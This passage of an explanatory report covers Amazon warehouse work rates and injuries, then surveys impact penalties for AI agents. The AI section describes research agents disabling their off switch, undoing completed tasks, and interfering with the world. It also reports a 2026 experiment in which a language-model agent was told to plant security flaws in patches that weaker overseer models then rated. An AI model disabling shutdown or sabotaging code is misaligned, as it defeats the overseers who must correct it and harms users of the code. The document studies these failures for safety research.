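Project Elderwand, a separate internal study from around 2021, avoided some of these problems by starting from the compression a picker's lower back undergoes over a ten-hour shift. Its team calculated how many picks would keep the total below a recommended level. The highest number they found acceptable was 1,940 picks per shift, or about 216 an hour excluding breaks, and the most cautious was 1,690.

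The average picker made 2,398 picks a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. Soteria's optimized rate of 341 an hour would mean 3,069 picks over nine working hours, 58 percent above Elderwand's limit. Either Soteria's statistical model underestimated the danger to backs or Elderwand's limit was too strict. The Senate staff could not learn how the team had chosen its threshold for compression.

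Elderwand's estimate of the benefit is questionable. The team predicted that limiting pickers to 1,940 picks would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1 percent cut, which suggests that the team assumed risk falls in proportion to picks. It separately estimated that each additional 100 items per shift raises the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. By that estimate, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3 or 4 percent. The two figures may refer to different kinds of injury, but the gap between them is too wide to treat the larger one as established.

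The team proposed enforcing the limit by adapting software that already suggested a 30-second break every hour. The new version would stop assigning work to anyone who was going too fast until they had rested. The team planned a preliminary trial to see how much this would disrupt operations, and warned that the trial would be too small to show any effect on injuries.

Amazon has since said the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective. An Amazon witness said more specifically that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. If so, the tool didn't slow pickers down, and the trial provided no evidence about whether slower picking would have protected their backs. The company could have tried a lower target instead. It kept the original 30-second breaks, although according to the Elderwand document they had not reduced musculoskeletal disorders.

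### Robots change the kind of injury

A fourth internal team, Business Intelligence, compared productivity with injuries across Amazon's warehouses from January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation in robotic warehouses and a weak one or none in several other types, and it could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness objected that the team had not accounted for changes over time or for how long employees had worked there. The objection is fair, because new workers, busy seasons and new equipment could affect both output and injuries.

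Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, researchers outside the company, estimated that robotic warehouses had about 40 percent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77 percent more non-severe injuries. At those rates, a traditional warehouse with 50 injuries of each kind would have 30 severe and about 89 non-severe injuries with robots, raising the total from 100 to about 119. The total would fall only if severe injuries made up more than about two-thirds of the original injuries.

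This pattern makes sense if robots take over some of the walking and hauling, which can cause serious accidents, and leave workers to repeat a few small movements much faster. It also somewhat resembles Amazon's overall record since 2020, which shows fewer lost-time cases and more light-duty ones, though the categories may not match exactly. The robotics result isn't a direct test of warehouse rates, because robots also change how people stand, reach and lift. But a firm that installed robots and kept the old pace might reduce severe injuries while adding fewer minor ones.

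### The case in Washington State

The most thorough public test of the evidence came after Washington State cited Amazon four times over conditions at three warehouses. The last citation concerned a warehouse in Kent, near Seattle. *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2022) reports that 10 of the 12 work processes inspectors evaluated there created a serious risk of injury to backs, shoulders, wrists or knees. The department blamed repetitive, strenuous movements combined with a fast pace. Because it had cited Amazon for similar hazards before, it classified the violation as willful and fined the company $60,000.

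Amazon appealed, and a judge heard the cases together in 2023. The state's ergonomists had estimated the risk with standard equations that assume an eight-hour day. The Chronicle, a Washington newspaper, reported that the inspectors thought these equations probably understated the danger at Amazon, where ten-hour shifts gave workers longer to get tired. A physician told the court he was worried about Amazon's use of "Taylorism".

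In July 2024 the judge, Stephen Pfeifer, dismissed all four citations. Amazon said he did so for lack of evidence (Insurance Journal, 2024). According to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), Pfeifer found that the company had a robust safety program and that the state had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs.

The ruling is evidence in Amazon's favor, since the judge heard from ergonomists, employees and other experts on both sides and considered the criticisms of Soteria. No opposing side tested the Senate staff's report in this way. But the state had to prove that particular jobs at particular warehouses were hazardous, and its failure to do so doesn't show that they were safe. A faster pace could cause a moderate number of extra injuries across hundreds of warehouses, yet its effect could be very hard to prove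 at any one workstation.

The state asked the Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals, which handles such disputes, to review the decision, arguing that injuries at these warehouses were far more common than in any other case the state had brought. The board refused in October 2024 without giving reasons in its order. The state then said it would appeal to superior court, where a judge could reconsider the case on the same record. It is unclear what became of that appeal.

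Federal regulators settled their own ergonomics cases against Amazon in December 2024. According to the US Department of Labor, the agreement required ergonomic measures across the company to protect workers from back injuries and other musculoskeletal disorders. The cases ended without a court ruling on whether the pace of work was hazardous.

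## Why did the harm not correct the target?

A picker with a torn shoulder handles fewer items, so a firm that wants more items has some reason to protect her. That reason was often weak. Firms could replace workers who were injured or worn out, many injuries were never recorded, strain could appear long after the firm had benefited from the work, and other people paid most of the costs. Managers may also have known about the harm and decided that the output was worth it. The evidence on turnover and on who pays is fairly good, but the evidence on what managers knew is poor.

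### Replacing the people who leave

The best early figures on turnover come from the Ford Motor Company. In 1913 it hired 50,448 men to keep an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover of 370 percent, according to *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986). This was high even for Detroit, where 200 percent was common. More than 7,300 men left in March alone. Ford dismissed 18 percent of them, 11 percent formally quit, and the other 71 percent missed five days in a row without an excuse.

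Ford could cope with turnover because most of its jobs took little learning. A student who worked there one summer some years later thought most men could master the movements in five to ten minutes. Raff and Summers therefore doubt that turnover was extremely costly. The company was also enormously profitable at the time.

Ford doesn't fit neatly into any of the three systems. It paid by the hour when most carmakers paid piece rates, as Raff notes in separate work, and its machinery increasingly set the pace. The men who left weren't necessarily hurt, and these figures don't separate out injuries. Experts at the time blamed the turnover on arbitrary foremen, unequal pay, poor conditions and monotony. But a firm that replaces its workforce almost four times a year will hardly notice a few more departures.

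In January 1914 Ford introduced a minimum wage of five dollars a day, which doubled most workers' pay. Productivity and profits rose, and the men worked noticeably harder. If losing workers put any pressure on Ford, the company responded by raising pay rather than slowing the work.

Amazon's turnover was lower than Ford's but still very high. *Amazon's warehouse problems?* (Mellor, 2022) reports from a leaked memo that it was 123 percent in 2019 and 159 percent in 2020, compared with 46 and 59 percent across American transportation and warehousing. Even if every worker injured in 2020 (6.6 per 100) had left, they would have made up only about 4 percent of departures.

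Replacing people cost money, unlike in the invented warehouse. Dupré, a reporter at Futurism, writes that other leaked documents put the cost of attrition across all levels of staff at $8 billion a year, and that only one in three people hired in 2021 stayed more than 90 days. Engadget, which obtained the documents, describes another estimate that cutting attrition by 15 percent would save $726 million a year.

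So Amazon had a financial reason to keep its workers, but injuries accounted for only a small part of it. *Pain Points*, a University of Illinois Chicago survey by Gutelius and Pinto (2023), found that among 307 warehouse workers who had quit, 12 percent gave work-related injury or ill health as their main reason, and another 18 percent gave the workload or pace.

A shortage of replacements can change this. The leaked memo warned that Amazon could run out of people to hire in the United States by 2024, though the company told Mellor that the document was a draft and didn't describe the actual situation. A former manager in Phoenix said that fear of losing workers had made it almost impossible to get fired. That would have weakened the threat of being fired for missing the warehouse rate. But the memo also estimated that each dollar-an-hour increase in the minimum wage would enlarge the hiring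 pool by 7 percent, so Amazon, like Ford, could raise pay and keep the same pace of work.

### Injuries that stay out of the records

First aid alone doesn't make an injury recordable, so whether an injury is recordable depends partly on the care the worker receives. Many Amazon warehouses have an on-site clinic, formerly called AMCARE, staffed mostly by emergency medical technicians and athletic trainers. Amazon's rules allow them to give only first aid.

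Amazon's written procedure allows workers to ask for outside care at any time, but Senate HELP Committee staff found signs of a different practice. In a 2022 presentation, the company told clinic staff how to prevent "Day 1 Send Outs", referrals to a doctor on the day a worker reports an injury. Some clinics followed a "21-day rule", treating workers themselves for three weeks before referring them. A safety manager described a worker who waited that long with a wrist fracture that needed surgery. Another safety employee said staff were supposed to do everything they could to keep injuries from becoming recordable.

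Federal inspectors also found gaps in the logs. The log at one New York warehouse omitted 11 injuries in a month and a half. At a Texas warehouse, Amazon had classed only about 33 of 476 injuries (7 percent) as recordable. The Senate staff counted at least 20 Amazon facilities with recordkeeping violations since 2022.

Amazon replied that its clinics do not delay outside treatment or hide injuries, that the recordkeeping faults were "small clerical errors", and that the total number of injuries is a "red herring". It has a point about the total, which includes small cuts that nobody is required to log, so the Texas percentage proves little by itself. More worryingly, in over a tenth of cases at the same site, the clinic had seen a worker ten or more times for one injury, which suggests that first aid wasn't enough.

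Amazon also said that the accusations about its clinics rested on anonymous anecdotes and a citation at a single warehouse, but inspectors had criticized delayed care at warehouses in several states. Still, Amazon has more than a thousand warehouses, and violations at 20 of them don't show what share of injuries is missing overall. National statistics, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses (Annual) News Release*, can't show this either, because they too are based on employers' own reports.

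An unrecorded injury can still reduce a worker's output. But managers may then see only that the worker is slow, and Amazon's system proposed warnings for slow workers.

### The Illinois survey

Gutelius and Pinto asked workers directly instead of relying on company records. Between April and August 2023, 1,484 current frontline workers from 451 Amazon facilities answered their online questionnaire. Of these workers, 69 percent had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion from the job, and 34 percent had done so at least three times.

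The researchers found these people through advertisements on Meta's apps, aimed at users who listed Amazon as their employer or lived near its warehouses. Respondents could win one of fifteen $175 gift cards. To catch impostors, the researchers put a fake warehouse code in the wording of the question about where people worked and threw out any response that gave it. They weighted the answers so that the sample matched Amazon's workforce by sex, race and ethnicity.

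Amazon objected that the research was "not a 'study'" but a social media survey by groups with an ulterior motive (Day 2023, *Half of Amazon's warehouse workers are injured after just 3 years*). The funders included Oxfam America and the pro-labor National Employment Law Project.

The objection to the recruitment is serious because weighting can correct for too many women or too few Hispanic workers, but not for people in pain being more likely to respond. If they were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 43 percent, not 69. But 64 percent of respondents said that safety was a high priority at Amazon, so the survey didn't attract only people with a grievance. The 69 percent also includes workers who reported exhaustion without pain, so it isn't an injury rate.

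About 32 percent of respondents who had been at Amazon for a year or less said they had been injured there. The company's official injury rate for 2022 was 6.7 per 100 workers. Some of the gap must come from bruises and other minor injuries that Amazon had no duty to log. Unreported injuries probably explain some of it too, since roughly a third of injured respondents had told nobody. About half of those who told nobody said the injury wasn't serious, and a quarter feared negative consequences.

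### Damage that appears after the output

A firm gets a picker's output the same day, but her back may take months or years to fail. Suppose she picks 20 more items an hour, or 800 more in a 40-hour week. After 100 weeks the firm has gained 80,000 items. If she then misses ten weeks and nobody covers for her, the firm loses 108,000 items at 270 an hour, and would have done better with the slower pace. If she leaves after 50 weeks, the firm keeps a gain of 40,000 items and loses nothing when her back fails later.

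High turnover makes the second outcome more likely. If a workforce stays the same size, the average hire stays about ten months at 123 percent annual turnover and just over three months at Ford's 370 percent. But some workers stay much longer. In the Illinois survey, 70 percent of respondents had been at Amazon for more than a year, so the company would still bear some of the cost of slow damage.

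It is harder to show how slowly the damage builds up. The share of respondents who had ever been injured at Amazon rose from 31 percent among those with less than six months there to 53 percent among those with more than five years. This share covers workers' whole time at the company, so it has to rise if the same people stay. But it rose surprisingly little. If a third of uninjured workers got hurt each year, nearly nine in ten would have been injured after five years. Perhaps many injured workers had left, or most injuries happen to beginners.

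Workers' views of their own health are somewhat better evidence. Among those with less than a year at Amazon, 29 percent said the job had harmed their physical health, compared with 45 percent of those with more than three years. But the survey didn't follow anyone over time, and some strain appears early, as it did in the poultry plants.

### Who pays for a work injury

Employers pay for work injuries mainly through workers' compensation, the insurance that covers medical bills and part of lost wages. Leigh and Marcin (2012), in *Workers’ Compensation Benefits and Shifting Costs for Occupational Injury and Illness*, estimated that it paid only 21 percent of the total cost in the United States in 2007. That total was about $250 billion, which they divided as follows:

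| Who paid | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and their families | 124.9 | 50% |
| Workers' compensation | 51.7 | 21% |
| Private health insurance | 32.9 | 13% |
| Federal government | 26.8 | 11% |
| State and local governments | 13.4 | 5% |

Workers' compensation paid about 45 percent of medical bills but only 12 percent of the other costs, which were lost earnings, lost fringe benefits and housework that injured people could no longer do. It isn't designed to cover fringe benefits or housework.

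These are rough estimates. The researchers multiplied the number of cases by average costs, and the $250 billion assumes that 40 percent of cases never reach the official statistics. They had no direct record of who paid the medical bills that workers' compensation didn't cover, so they assumed the split was the same as for American health care in general. Employers also bear some costs that the table leaves out or doesn't attribute to them, since many help pay for private health insurance. Even so, the estimates would have to be very wrong for employers to bear most of the cost.

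Part of the shortfall arises because many injured workers don't file claims. KCUR (2015) reported OSHA figures showing that fewer than 40 percent of eligible workers apply for compensation. In the Illinois survey, 19 percent of injured workers had filed a claim, though some of their injuries may have been too minor to qualify.

Injured workers who do receive benefits can still lose a lot of income. An OSHA report, *Adding Inequality to Injury*, cites a study of New Mexico workers who received compensation for lost wages. Over the next ten years, they earned about 15 percent less than they would have without the injury.

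Unpaid time off shifts costs in the same way, because a worker who stays home with a sore back loses her wages. *Handling Hardship*, a follow-up from the same Illinois researchers at the Center for Urban Economic Development, found that people who had taken such time off were far more likely to have trouble affording food, housing and bills. Poverty could also have contributed to their poor health, but either way they had little money to cover the lost wages.

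### Harm that managers knew about

The Senate HELP Committee staff concluded that Amazon had accepted worker injuries as part of doing business. They based this largely on its leaders' rejection of internal proposals to slow the work, but those leaders had received conflicting advice about the size of the risk.

Much less is known about managers under the older systems. Taylor denied that his tasks injured anyone. Experts complained to Hoxie that managers had overruled them, but they left no account of anyone weighing injuries against output. Adam Smith's early warning about piece rates isn't evidence of what a particular mill owner or grower believed.

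| Why the harm had little effect on the target | Scientific management | Piece rates | Warehouse rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers replaced injured workers | Likely, since simpler jobs made workers easier to replace; no count of those who left injured | Plausible; most studies missed people who had left | Strong evidence of high turnover at Amazon; weaker on how much of it injuries caused |
| Injuries went uncounted | Yes; no known records compare timed and untimed workers | Likely, since reporting costs a pieceworker money; amount unknown | Good evidence at some Amazon sites; total unknown |
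| Strain appeared late | Suspected; nobody followed the workers | Suspected; little long-term evidence | Some evidence, from one survey |
| Others paid | Likely; no estimate | Likely; national estimate doesn't separate pieceworkers | Likely; national estimate doesn't separate warehouses |
| Managers knew and accepted it | Evidence missing | Evidence mostly missing | Disputed |

### Unforeseen harm and outweighed harm

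The invented warehouse example shows why a harm nobody foresaw needs a different remedy from one a manager knew about and judged worth the output.

Suppose a manager thinks each injury is as bad as losing 100 weeks of work, but wrongly believes that a rate of 350 items an hour causes no more injuries than 300. She sets the rate at 350. Once she learns that the higher rate causes more injuries, she lowers it to 300. Better records, a trial of the new rate at one site, or a follow-up of people who had left would each be enough to protect her workers.

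A second manager counts each injury as one lost week of work, because that is all the firm loses. He has the right figures and still chooses the faster rate of 350, so more research won't change his mind. Somebody would have to make each injury cost the firm more than 86 weeks of work, forbid the faster rate, or give workers enough power to refuse it.

Real firms can fall between these two, because managers have some influence over what they find out. If a firm's clinic is under pressure to record fewer cases, the people who set the work rate may honestly believe it is safe. Asking the firm for better records may then achieve little, and someone outside it would have to count the cases.

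## How does an impact penalty measure side effects?

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world relative to a reference point, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every possible harm. These penalties have worked well in tiny simulated worlds and moderately well in one larger game, but researchers have tested them very little on the language-model agents in use in 2026.

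### Too many vases to list

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and no designer can list every side effect in advance. They suggested an "impact regularizer", which would penalize any change to the environment or limit how much change the robot can cause. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of a room may reflect what people want.

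"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why such a penalty is hard to define. If it measures any difference from the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing things. Comparing the robot's behavior with doing nothing avoids that problem, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing.

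In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered a far more powerful AI and compared the world in which it is running with one in which a chance fault blocked the signal to switch it on. Because every action moves some atoms, they proposed describing the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI's impact would be the largest difference that switching it on makes to the probability of any combination of these values. Making a few more paperclips would barely affect the variables, but taking over the world's resources would change many of them.

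Such a penalty would also prevent large changes that people want. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using two AIs, each of which calculates one of the laser's two coordinates and bases its decisions only on worlds where the other AI is switched off. Each can then give its coordinate without predicting any effect, because the laser would miss with only one coordinate. They acknowledged that this would fail if the AIs could see each other working.

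### Reward minus weighted deviation

Most later proposals fit a formula that Lindner and colleagues used to compare them:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The *baseline* is the state of the world with which the agent's effects are compared. The *deviation measure*, d, turns the difference between the two states into a number. The *penalty weight*, λ, sets how much reward one unit of that number costs. (Armstrong and Levinstein wrote this weight as μ, and some other researchers write it as β.)

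The penalty's weight, λ, has to allow the damage a task requires while preventing the rest. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose each broken object counts as one unit of deviation, the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 2 points, and a three-egg omelette earns 50 points. With λ at 10, the agent avoids the vase because the 10-point penalty exceeds the 2 points it would gain, but it still makes the omelette because the penalty for the eggs is 30 points. With λ at 1 it breaks the vase, and with λ at 20 it won't make the omelette.

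### The vase on the conveyor belt

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. The agent's task, reaching a goal square, had nothing to do with the sushi. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.

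An *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing the current world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*.

In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a vase is moving toward the end of a belt, where it will fall and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase now counts as a deviation on every remaining step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain, the agent loses 18 points by leaving the vase safe but only 4 by putting it back on the belt, where it breaks four steps later. The agent has already collected its 50 points, so it puts the vase back.

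*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. The baseline compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step alone. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase. Doing nothing afterwards adds no penalty, but putting the vase back would, because it is a new deviation.

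A stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm, though. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice from the moment of the action, once with the action and once without it, and compare the results.

Even this remedy can fail. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The simulation shows the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so the agent has no reason to close it, whereas the original inaction baseline would give it one.

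Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. According to Lindner and colleagues, the difference is that opening the door was only a means to the task, while saving the vase was the purpose of the task. They found in 2021 that no existing baseline could distinguish the two cases.

Using either inaction baseline also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The penalty is then measured against the crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to it.

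### Relative reachability

A deviation measure could simply ask whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But one irreversible action already gives the highest possible penalty, so after breaking one vase the agent could break a hundred more for free. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* instead counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

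The sum covers every possible state s. R(x; s) is the *reachability* of s from x. In its simplest form, this is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from x to s. A discounted version also accounts for distance. If s is n steps away, its reachability is γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. The max(…, 0) means that only losses of reachability count.

For example, suppose a box blocks the way to a goal in a grid with 20 possible arrangements of agent and box. The agent can reach all 20 under the baseline. Pushing the box into a corner leaves 5 reachable, so d is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Pushing it sideways leaves 18, so d is 0.1, but this route takes two extra steps, which lose 1 point each. If the penalty applies once, the agent takes the sideways route when the difference in penalty, λ × 0.65, is greater than 2, or when λ is above about 3.1.

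Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar grid, where the agent gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point per move. An agent penalized only for making the baseline unreachable always pushed the box into the corner, because moving the box in either direction made the exact starting position unreachable. With a relative reachability penalty, the agent nearly always took the safer route, whichever baseline they used.

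These results show each penalty at its best. For every penalty and grid, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored highest on the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. Someone who could calculate that score in a real application could use it directly as the reward.

The exact method also quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, because it requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other. A world with 10,000 states has about 100 million such pairs.

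### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measured impact by an agent's ability to pursue other goals. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the most reward it could expect if it pursued that goal from now on. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalizes any action that changes this amount for a set of auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

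reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after the agent takes action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the total attainable utility turns the penalty into a proportion, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, and doing nothing leaves their attainable utilities at 10, 8 and 6, for a total of 24. A destructive shortcut would change them to 4, 8 and 3. The absolute changes add up to 9, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty for the shortcut is 0.67 × 9 ÷ 24, or about 0.25. The penalty for a careful step that changes the utilities to 9.5, 8.3 and 6 is about 0.02.

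The auxiliary goals can be random. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal, and the agent first explored to learn how well it could pursue each one. They argued that random goals work because a large change tends to affect many goals at once. Breaking a machine affects the agent's ability to pursue every goal that depends on the machine, probably including whatever the designer really wanted. In one grid, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

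The penalty counts gains in attainable utility as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without being penalized. An agent can't pursue anything after it is switched off, so disabling the switch increases the utility it can attain.

Turner and colleagues compared the methods on five small grids. The agent received 1 point for finishing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

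| Grid | Behavior to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person walking back and forth | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
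| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison is weaker evidence about the two deviation measures than the table suggests. Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used a stepwise baseline and also penalized gains.

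The successful agent also had a perfect model of the grid, which it used to simulate nine steps ahead. A version without the model failed the off-switch test. In a simplified case where the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, disabling the switch is worth 250, and waiting one more step before disabling it is worth 249. A one-step comparison therefore gives a difference of only 1, although the agent would lose nearly all of that value if it were switched off.

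### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues started from a reason for caring about side effects at all: people may want to use the same world for something else afterward. A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it. They paid the agent a bonus for leaving possible future tasks achievable:

bonus = λ × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Vᵢ is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from the current state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state, and every state was equally likely to be the goal.

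With γ at 0.9, a task that requires an intact vase three steps away contributes 0.9³, or about 0.73, before weighting. The task contributes nothing if the vase is broken.

On its own, this bonus led the agent to take the customer's sushi, because a future task might need it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a hypothetical second agent that had followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it, so Vᵢ becomes γ to the power of the larger of their two step counts. The second agent could never complete a task that needs the eaten sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness. In that case, the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

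The agent with this filter left the sushi alone and avoided the side effects in the vase grid, the box grid and a puzzle with two movable boxes. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes, but a neural network that estimated the bonus from sampled tasks reduced side effects there from 3 per episode to about 1. The researchers used the largest weight that still let the agent finish its task, a more realistic way of choosing it than in their earlier experiments.

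This method compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start, so offsetting can return. For example, the agent might put the rescued vase back on the belt. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues address this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues objected that a large enough reward could also outweigh harmful side effects, that some tasks have no clear end, and that the agent would gain a new reason to resist being switched off.

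| Method | What counts as harm | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | States the agent can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly | The set of states, a "do nothing" action and a way to predict its results |
| Attainable utility preservation | Any change, up or down, in the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals | Auxiliary goals (which can be random), a "do nothing" action and, for delayed harm, a model of the world |
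| Future tasks | Tasks the agent could no longer do, or only more slowly, though inaction would have kept them possible | The likely future tasks and a baseline policy |

All three measure what the agent itself could do next. None of them measures whether anyone is worse off.

### SafeLife

Turner and colleagues first tested their method on five small grids, each with only dozens of states and one possible side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. It adapts Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent moves through the grid and earns reward for building or removing patterns of cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, but the benchmark records how much it disturbs them.

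Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted attainable utility preservation to this game, which has billions of states, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, then trained on its real task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

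| Task | Side effects, as a share of an ordinary agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty should make the task harder. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. They also compared it with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the two harder tasks without randomly appearing cells, the simple penalty prevented more side effects but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simple penalty usually earned nothing.

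The results varied between sets of levels. In a separate experiment on the easy building levels, side effects were just over half those of an ordinary agent, rather than 28 percent. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of the result in the small grids. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. The main results come from levels the agents had trained on. When every episode used a new level, side effects rose but stayed below the ordinary agent's.

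### Why the weight is hard to set

Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a penalty weight so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warned that the range of useful weights might be very narrow or might not exist. A designer could lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next step could take the AI straight from doing nothing to being dangerous.

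In SafeLife, raising the maximum penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. In the small grids, any λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary utility to zero, which made the net reward for success 1 − λ.

The range may be even narrower for an agent that predicts consequences better. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently good forecaster would see that even walking across a room changes the later weather. Every action would then appear to have a large impact.

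Changing the weight of an impact penalty can't correct a measure that counts the wrong thing. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each ton of waste. One process releases 10 tons of poison, and another releases 20 tons of oxygen for the same output. The AI chooses the poison, which incurs the smaller penalty, at every weight low enough for the plant to operate.

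### Adjusting the weight during use

Several years later, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still found low impact hard to define formally. One of the main advances since then concerns the weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, change it after every decision:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 if the decision was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. With η at 0.3 and α at 5 percent, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless decisions cancel out one harmful one, so λ keeps rising as long as more than one decision in 20 is harmful. Eventually λ is high enough that the system always chooses the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless.

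They proved that after t + 1 decisions, the average loss exceeds α by at most ((λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ (t + 1), where λ₀ is the first weight and λ̄ is the weight at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, this limit is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and shrinks with further decisions.

The penalty has the same form as in attainable utility preservation, but it uses ratings from a group of *overseers* instead of attainable utilities. An overseer can be any program, such as a small language model, that rates a proposed action. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's rating of the action differs from its rating of the baseline.

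Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A language-model agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three patches for each problem, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. They used ten calls to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate every patch, with the minimal patch as the baseline.

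| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rule for adjusting λ would eventually push the rate of flaws down to the target even if the ratings were poor, so the fact that the method kept close to its targets isn't evidence that the overseers recognized the flaws. A better test is how many problems the system solved at a given rate of flaws. Choosing the thorough patch at random one time in 11, and the minimal patch otherwise, would also give a rate of 5 percent and solve about 41 of the 300 problems. With the penalty, the system solved 43, so the overseers seem to have added little in this test.

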